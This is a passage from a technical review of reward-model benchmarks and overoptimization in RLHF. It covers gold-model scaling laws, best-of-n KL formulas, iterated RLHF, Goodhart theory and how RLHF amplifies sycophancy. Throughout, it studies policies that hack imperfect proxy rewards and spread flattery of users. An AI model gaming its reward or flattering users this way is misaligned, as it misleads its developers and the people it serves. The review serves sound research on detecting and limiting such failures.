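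The best pairwise accuracy among 24 reward models was 69.97%, from a version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model that ranked all four responses at once, had the best result at picking one response from four, with 49.27% against 25% for guessing. But it kept the same ranking across all three phrasings only 16% of the time, compared with about 58% for the Skywork model. The generative reward models that ranked whole lists were the least stable here, although generative reward models held up best across languages in M-RewardBench.

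The benchmarks also give conflicting results on whether DPO or scalar-head reward models are more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that a DPO model's implicit reward was more accurate than a scalar-head model trained on the same data, as long as the original model was available for comparison. In RMGAP, the scalar-head version of Tulu 3 8B scored 62.7% and the DPO version scored 55.4%.

RMGAP relies on language models for its prompts, responses and most of its quality checks, although Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand. They did not test whether a high score leads to a better policy.

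A user may also have preferences that the prompt doesn't mention. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from a dataset that pairs people's questions with their past questions and a list of what each person wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the list and another that avoided it, giving 2,830 pairs. Human raters gave the preferred responses about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's wishes and the others about 1.5. The preferred responses also scored somewhat higher on general quality (4.9–5.0 against 4.3–4.7), so the pairs don't completely isolate personal taste.

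Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the responses, reached the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%. This is limited evidence about personalization, because by default Ma and colleagues don't show the reward model anything about the user. They left out the user's raw history because adding it lowered accuracy. Without information about the user, a reward model can't learn what that person wants, and Ma and colleagues think it beats chance because individual wishes partly overlap with what most people like. The result does show how far a single standard of quality falls short for individual users. Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark's scores track the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO better than an earlier personalized benchmark's do.

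*UXBench Pro* (2026) extends this kind of test to multi-turn conversations, on the grounds that RMB and RewardBench 2 mostly measure correctness and usefulness in alignment rather than what different users prefer.

### Inputs nobody wrote down

Each of these benchmarks tests for a fault its designers had thought of. The formatting clue in RewardBench's math items went unreported for a year until Wu and colleagues tested for it. They point out that nobody can list all the ways a reward model's inputs might differ from its training data. Benchmarks may miss even deliberate damage. In one experiment, harmful fine-tuning barely lowered a reward model's RewardBench 2 score.

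A test of this size is also likely to miss the rare faults that optimization tends to find. If a reward model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 1,865 prompts has an 83% chance of including none of the prompts it fails on.

Optimized responses, such as the wedding parties, are the hardest inputs for a benchmark to cover because they don't exist until someone trains a policy against the reward model. Developers can add them to the benchmark afterwards and retrain the reward model, but a policy trained against the new version may learn other ways to score highly.

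## Measuring what happens as optimization increases

Optimization experiments produce responses that fixed benchmarks lack. Researchers increase optimization in small steps and compare the proxy reward with a reference score at each step, which gives them a curve instead of a single accuracy figure.

There is a good case for judging reward models only by how response quality changes as optimization increases, because a reward model's reliability depends on how strongly a developer optimizes against it. The same model may choose well among 16 responses and badly among 16,000, which a single accuracy figure can't show. A curve of quality against optimization shows how much a developer gains, where the gains stop and how fast quality falls afterwards. It also reflects the rare errors and unfamiliar responses that fixed comparisons mostly miss. Malik and colleagues had to train a policy against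 their top-scoring reward model to learn that it barely improved the policy.

The main drawback is that each curve needs its own optimization run and reference scores for many thousands of responses. The curve's shape may depend on the policy and the algorithm as well as the reward model. People could supply the reference scores, but the labelling would be very expensive because the effects are small and there are many measurements.

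### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score was always labeled "preferred". This gave 100,000 comparisons, and they held back 10,000 for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

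The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. It was a GPT-3 model, like the reward models, and had already been trained on human-written demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, and used a KL penalty in only one set of experiments. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting average.

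One prompt in the paper asks, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, which had the highest proxy score so far (0.95) and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts jump around like this, and smooth curves appear only when the scores are averaged over many prompts. (The gold model preferred the pothole to the sponge, which hints at its own limits as a reference.)

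### Putting a number on optimization

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling is convenient here because it performs reliably and is easy to analyze mathematically, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out.

Suppose we rank every response the policy might write by its proxy score and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n responses has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, and the average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so

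$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Multiplying n by 60 adds only about 4 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula for best-of-n divergence, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. This is usually the case for long, open-ended answers but may not be for one-word answers.

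### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They found that two simple formulas fit the averaged curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method and reward model. (This β is unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty in RLHF.) Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization produces gains at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains.

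Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a value of βd. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the reward model, since raising α/β from 3 to 4 multiplies the KL at the peak by 7.4.

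In a made-up case of best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n−1)/n = 6.25 gives an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

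Four samples achieve more than half of the maximum gain in gold reward. Going from 100 samples to 1,400, where the peak is, adds only 6%, and even at 60,000 samples the gold reward is only 7% below its peak. With these coefficients, a developer using best-of-n would waste a lot of compute long before lowering the gold reward substantially. If a better reward model halved β to 0.1, the peak would move to 200 billion samples, which nobody would reach in practice.

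In the reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Training for twice as long moves the policy about twice as far, whereas doubling n in best-of-n sampling at n = 1,000 barely moves it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they then used up to 60,000 samples. This 60-fold increase in samples raised the distance d only from 2.4 to 3.2. They chose the reinforcement learning formula, however, after seeing the data. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization. A version without this flaw extrapolated substantially worse.

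Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold reward eventually falls. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise, and the gold reward is also normally distributed with the same variance as the noise, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy reward and never turns down. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or something besides noise contributes to the fall. They attribute it mostly to distribution shift, which is a plausible interpretation of β, but the experiments don't test it directly.

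*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n sampling either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as n increases. It could therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. The theorem seems to need one more condition, though, because the curve can turn twice if the true reward of responses rises, falls and rises again as their proxy score increases.

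### What changes the curve

**Reward-model size.** With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the results with the same α for every proxy and a β that fell with size. Under that fit, larger reward models allow more optimization before the gains stop, but they don't make early optimization more productive.

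**Training data.** More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of this setup.

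A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This was surprising because a stronger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner.

Newer evidence on policy size is mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained against a weak grader, and the share of newly credited points that a panel of stronger models rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three. But in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that when the reward model reasoned before judging, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion one around step 320. These results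 use training steps instead of KL, so they don't strictly conflict with the earlier one.

Adding a KL penalty, as is standard practice, let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL but no higher gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the two rewards, making the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

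Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to reach its peak gold reward and to go past it. A budget of 10 nats therefore corresponds to very different amounts of optimization in the two methods, so KL is a poor way to compare them. The methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards and reaches a higher peak gold reward.

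These results all come from one family of GPT-3-era models and one set of prompts, so the fitted coefficients are of little use to a developer today. Later researchers could test the general pattern: whether the same hump appears with other methods, whether fresh data removes it, and how its height depends on the amount of data.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

The same decline appears with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 then judged how often the policy's summary was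 better than the one in the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under weak constraints, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model did better and showed little or no decline with IPO. Model size therefore mattered more than in the earlier experiment, which makes sense because a larger DPO policy is also a larger implicit reward model.

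Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning law to these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The results support a rise and then a fall in win rate as optimization increases, but they don't favour either law.

Adding a correction for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. Length had been an obvious possible cause because DPO policies tend to write longer and longer answers.

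Their explanation is that very different policies can minimize the DPO loss. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with one label for A over B, one for B over A, and none involving C. The loss depends only on the probability of A relative to B, so it is lowest when the two are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and gives the unlabeled C the other 98%.

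This shows that the loss permits this drift, but training might still avoid it. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small network on an artificial task with a single preference pair. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, while the sequences in the pair became less likely.

### Repeated rounds with fresh labels

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar responses, an obvious remedy is iterated RLHF, the repeated rounds with fresh labels that Gao and colleagues wanted to see tested. Their log k prediction comes from splitting a distance d into k equal rounds and adding up the gains:

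$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

By this formula the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in a simulated setting. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round used new gold labels for 1,000 instructions, and they repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

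The extra rounds helped a lot. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even in that range. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, though, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in every arrangement tested.

One of the two choices that mattered most was what to do with old labels. Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Averaging the successive reward models, which takes less compute and also reuses old information, gave no clear advantage over using only the latest one, at least with the smaller proxy reward models.

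The second was which policy each round should start from. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, runs that had once overoptimized could not recover, and by the third and fourth rounds their average gold reward was no better than zero. Starting partway between the old and new policies helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

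These results broadly fit the predicted slowdown, but they do not cleanly test the formula. The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round stopped, and that option failed here. It might have worked if each round had stopped earlier, since Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, often well past the peak. The formula also assumes that α and β stay the same, whereas the pool of labels kept growing in their best setup.

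### How much optimization the data can support

Every new round costs labels, and Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for what more labels buy. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Write M for the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K for the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move. Their law says that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

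$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the KL budget K and the amount of data limits the gain. With plenty of data, the gain grows like √K, which matches the initial part of both earlier curves fairly well. Increasing K doesn't increase the gain when there is little data.

The law comes from a simple model. The gold rewards of a large pool of possible responses are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses responses independently of their rewards, while the optimized policy is based on M comparisons between responses in the pool. The proof gives two separate upper bounds on the optimized policy's gain.

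The first ceiling comes from the budget. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. For normally distributed rewards, it says that for every positive number t,

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right side as small as possible and gives a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM on average suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. At best, then, the policy picks the top response among about 2pM. On average, the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and the exact version of the argument gives a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

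Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these ceilings. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the responses completely. The policy then draws a random group of up to $e^K$ suitable responses and picks the best. Since log √M is half of log M, this comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. The same form holds when the labels are noisy, as long as the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model.

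### Testing the law

The experiment resembles the 2022 one but uses newer, larger models. The gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and had a 4-billion-parameter policy write 600 responses to each, giving 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest point on the curve of gold reward against n.

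They then fitted four formulas to these peaks. The table gives each formula's R², the share of the variation it explains, for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels.

| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth like M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the gain follows √log M or log M. As M rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two formulas have almost the same shape over that range. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin, but the difference was not significant for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

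The fit was still good when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that is the exact solution for RLHF. It was slightly worse (R² between 0.947 and 0.963) with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels.

If the law is right, adding more data of the same kind soon brings very slow improvement. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, or raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Going from 1,000 to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 35%. The KL budget should also grow slowly, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data, since the natural log of 10 is about 2.3.

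These figures use the simplest form of the law. The theorem contains log(pM) instead of log M, so if few of the compared responses suit any one prompt, the early comparisons help more than the simple version implies. The fitted curves also include a constant, so a measured gain need not double exactly when √log M does. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and its smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A developer who collects one comparison for each of many prompts may see a different curve.

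A more basic problem is that a comparison in the theoretical model gives no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models are useful because they generalize, and every test prompt in the experiment was new. The theory suggested a formula that then fit the data well, but it doesn't explain how the proxies produced their gains.

The result also doesn't explain why gold reward declines, because its proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the data. For that proxy, average proxy and gold rewards are always equal, so a larger KL budget can never lower the average gold reward. The ideal curve flattens past the limit set by the data, while the curves Gao and colleagues measured turn down.

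## Deriving when a flawed reward is safe to optimize

Each optimization experiment covers only a few policies, prompts and reward models, so its results may not hold for the next reward model, whereas a theorem holds in every case that meets its assumptions. A developer who could check those assumptions would know before training which failures the theorem rules out.

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse argues for quantitative guarantees that rest on assumptions other people can inspect. Skalse doubts that experiments alone can give enough assurance about very powerful systems, and expects reward optimization to become more important because inventing new strategies takes something like reward maximization. A chess program that only imitates people, for example, stays near their level.

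### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy measures the goal with some error. Choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors, so the winners are worse than they look. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal were related, as in the wedding party example.

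In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. The correlation between length and quality is an example if, as Gao and colleagues suggest, both come from a third feature such as informativeness. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone, or a capable enough policy, to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

The regressional case has a simple formula. Let the proxy reward U be the true reward V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The average true reward of responses with proxy reward u is then

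$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u$$

When the true reward V and the error X have equal variances, half of the proxy gain is real, as in the earlier example of a noisy proxy. V and X then have the same distribution, so each contributes half of U on average. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, only a quarter of the gain is real. Whatever the variances, the true reward never falls as u rises.

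### When hacking is impossible

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets the strictest standard for a proxy reward. Under this standard, a proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

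This guarantee no longer holds if the robot can randomize its actions. If it cleans only the attic, it earns 1 point under both rewards. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, it earns an average of 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in any finite environment. Suppose the available policies include every small variation on some policy, and neither reward treats all the policies as equal. The proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof uses the fact that expected reward can be calculated by multiplying the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes it, then adding the results. If two such sums rank policies differently,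 they increase in different directions, so some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, because they also include every small variation on some policy.

With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and a proxy can only rank the two correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal.

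A language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so the negative result applies to it. But the result shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training would make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though training is very unlikely to pass through such a policy.

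### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward is how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between two reward functions' directions measures how much they disagree, and at an angle of zero they rank all policies identically.

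Suppose the proxy reward points 30° east of north and the true reward points 30° west of north. A policy that follows the proxy gains 1 unit of proxy reward and 0.5 units of true reward for each unit of distance, until it reaches a wall that runs from east to west. It can then slide east along the wall, which still gains 0.5 units of proxy reward per unit of distance but loses 0.5 units of true reward.

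Slower growth in the proxy reward is a warning sign. If the angle is at most θ, the true reward cannot fall while the proxy reward grows by more than sin θ per unit of distance. Above that rate, the policy is moving within 90° − θ of the proxy direction, and so within 90° of the true one. A safe rule is therefore to stop when the rate falls to sin θ or below. In the example, sin 60° is about 0.87, so the policy stops at the wall, where the rate drops from 1 to 0.5.

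Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The stopping rule needs an upper bound on the angle. If a developer sets the bound too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

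### Rare but enormous errors

In RLHF, developers usually rely on a KL penalty instead of such a rule. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well the penalty protects against over-optimization depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from that policy arbitrarily close to zero.

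One such policy raises the probability of exceeding a huge score t to c/t, which increases the average score by about c or more. For example, if the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and c = 10 and t = 10,000, the new policy exceeds t once in 1,000 responses instead of once in a trillion. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02 nats, and a larger t makes the divergence even smaller. If the starting probability is instead e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

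When the huge scores come from errors, the true reward may not improve, since 999 of every 1,000 responses are as good as before. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found a similar divide without a KL penalty. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

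Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search found a text that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02.

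These tests suggest the two reward models were not vulnerable in this way, but the tests measured scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues also think real reward models violate the independence assumption behind their reassuring result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the problem without assuming independence.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Low error on the training data does not guarantee that a reward is safe to optimize. Lukas Fluri and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper, listed in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, that a policy optimizing such a reward can still have high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best available policy. The earlier example of a flaw in 1 response in 1,000 shows how this can happen.

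Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a guarantee by also limiting how far the policy moves from where it started. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. A proxy can meet this requirement and still be badly wrong about behaviour that the starting policy rarely shows. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive as people usually do. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the starting policy had.

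If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, the guarantee is

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change in the starting policy's probabilities. The bound holds because the proxy is the sum of r times the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1−r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average remainder by at most √(1−r²) times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

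For best-of-n sampling with r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, this guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.44 standard deviations at n = 4 and at least 0.19 at n = 16. Beyond about 20 samples, the correlation alone no longer guarantees an improvement, because χ² grows roughly in proportion to n while the proxy gain grows very slowly. The true reward may well keep rising after that.

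Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing χ² instead of KL because χ² is much more sensitive to large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the heavy-tailed example, the change with a KL of 0.02 nats has a χ² of about a million. They also apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches, as well as the actions it chooses. Their method worked better than the usual KL penalty in four settings, including RLHF. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the right penalty strength depends on r. A developer can estimate r only with some independent measure of the true reward.

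### When there are too many outcomes to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. In their simplest model, each outcome has a small chance of being safe, and the agent can reach only a small share of all outcomes. The designer has to fix the proxy reward before knowing which outcomes the agent can reach. The agent then brings about the reachable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

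If the agent can reach one outcome in L, the outcomes can be divided into L groups, of which only one will turn out to be reachable. The proxy therefore needs a safe outcome at the top of most groups, and information about one group says nothing about the others. This gives

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; L \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{required chance of safety} \,\|\, \text{chance that a random outcome is safe})$$

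Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time, and the agent can reach one outcome in a billion. Each group needs 5.5 bits, so the reward needs 5.5 billion bits. A comparison label provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 5.5 billion comparisons.

In the settings Marklund and colleagues consider, the danger comes from an agent's competence, since random behaviour is fairly harmless. They also prove that some proxy with very little information can improve on random behaviour if the designer limits optimization enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

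The bound assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but real reward models generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number of bits would still be enormous. Their argument assumes that the agent can reach either all or none of the outcomes in a cluster. If clusters are broad and the agent can usually reach at least one outcome in each, the bound is far smaller. They leave open whether the danger applies to systems that no longer learn after deployment.

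### Predicting which features will spread

Theory can also predict a particular failure, starting from the exact solution for RLHF, which weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Let g be any feature of a response, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]\,/\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, and subtracting its old average gives

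$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

With weak optimization (a large β), $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. For a feature that is present in a share p of responses, this equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\text{mean reward with the feature} - \text{mean reward without it}\big)$$

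If 20% of responses flatter the user and score 0.5 points higher on average, then at β = 2 the share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 2, or 4 percentage points. The reward model might still give its highest scores to honest answers. Flattery spreads because it scores better than the average honest answer, many of which may be poor. Under strong optimization the highest scores matter more than the averages, and the direction can reverse. (A reward that varies little between responses changes the policy only slowly, even if it ranks them perfectly.)

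In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the formula to responses that agree with a user's false belief. They also show that, with unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when labellers' log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive on average.

This condition is different from labellers usually preferring agreement, because a few blatant errors that almost every labeller rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. If labellers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so correction gets the higher reward.

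Shapira and colleagues tested prompts in which users suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. They had measured the difference in average scores on responses from a different language model than the one used for best-of-n sampling, so the test's design did not guarantee that the two results would match.

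Best-of-n sampling only selects among responses that the starting policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can create new behaviour, which makes it a harder test.

### Testing the prediction on robots

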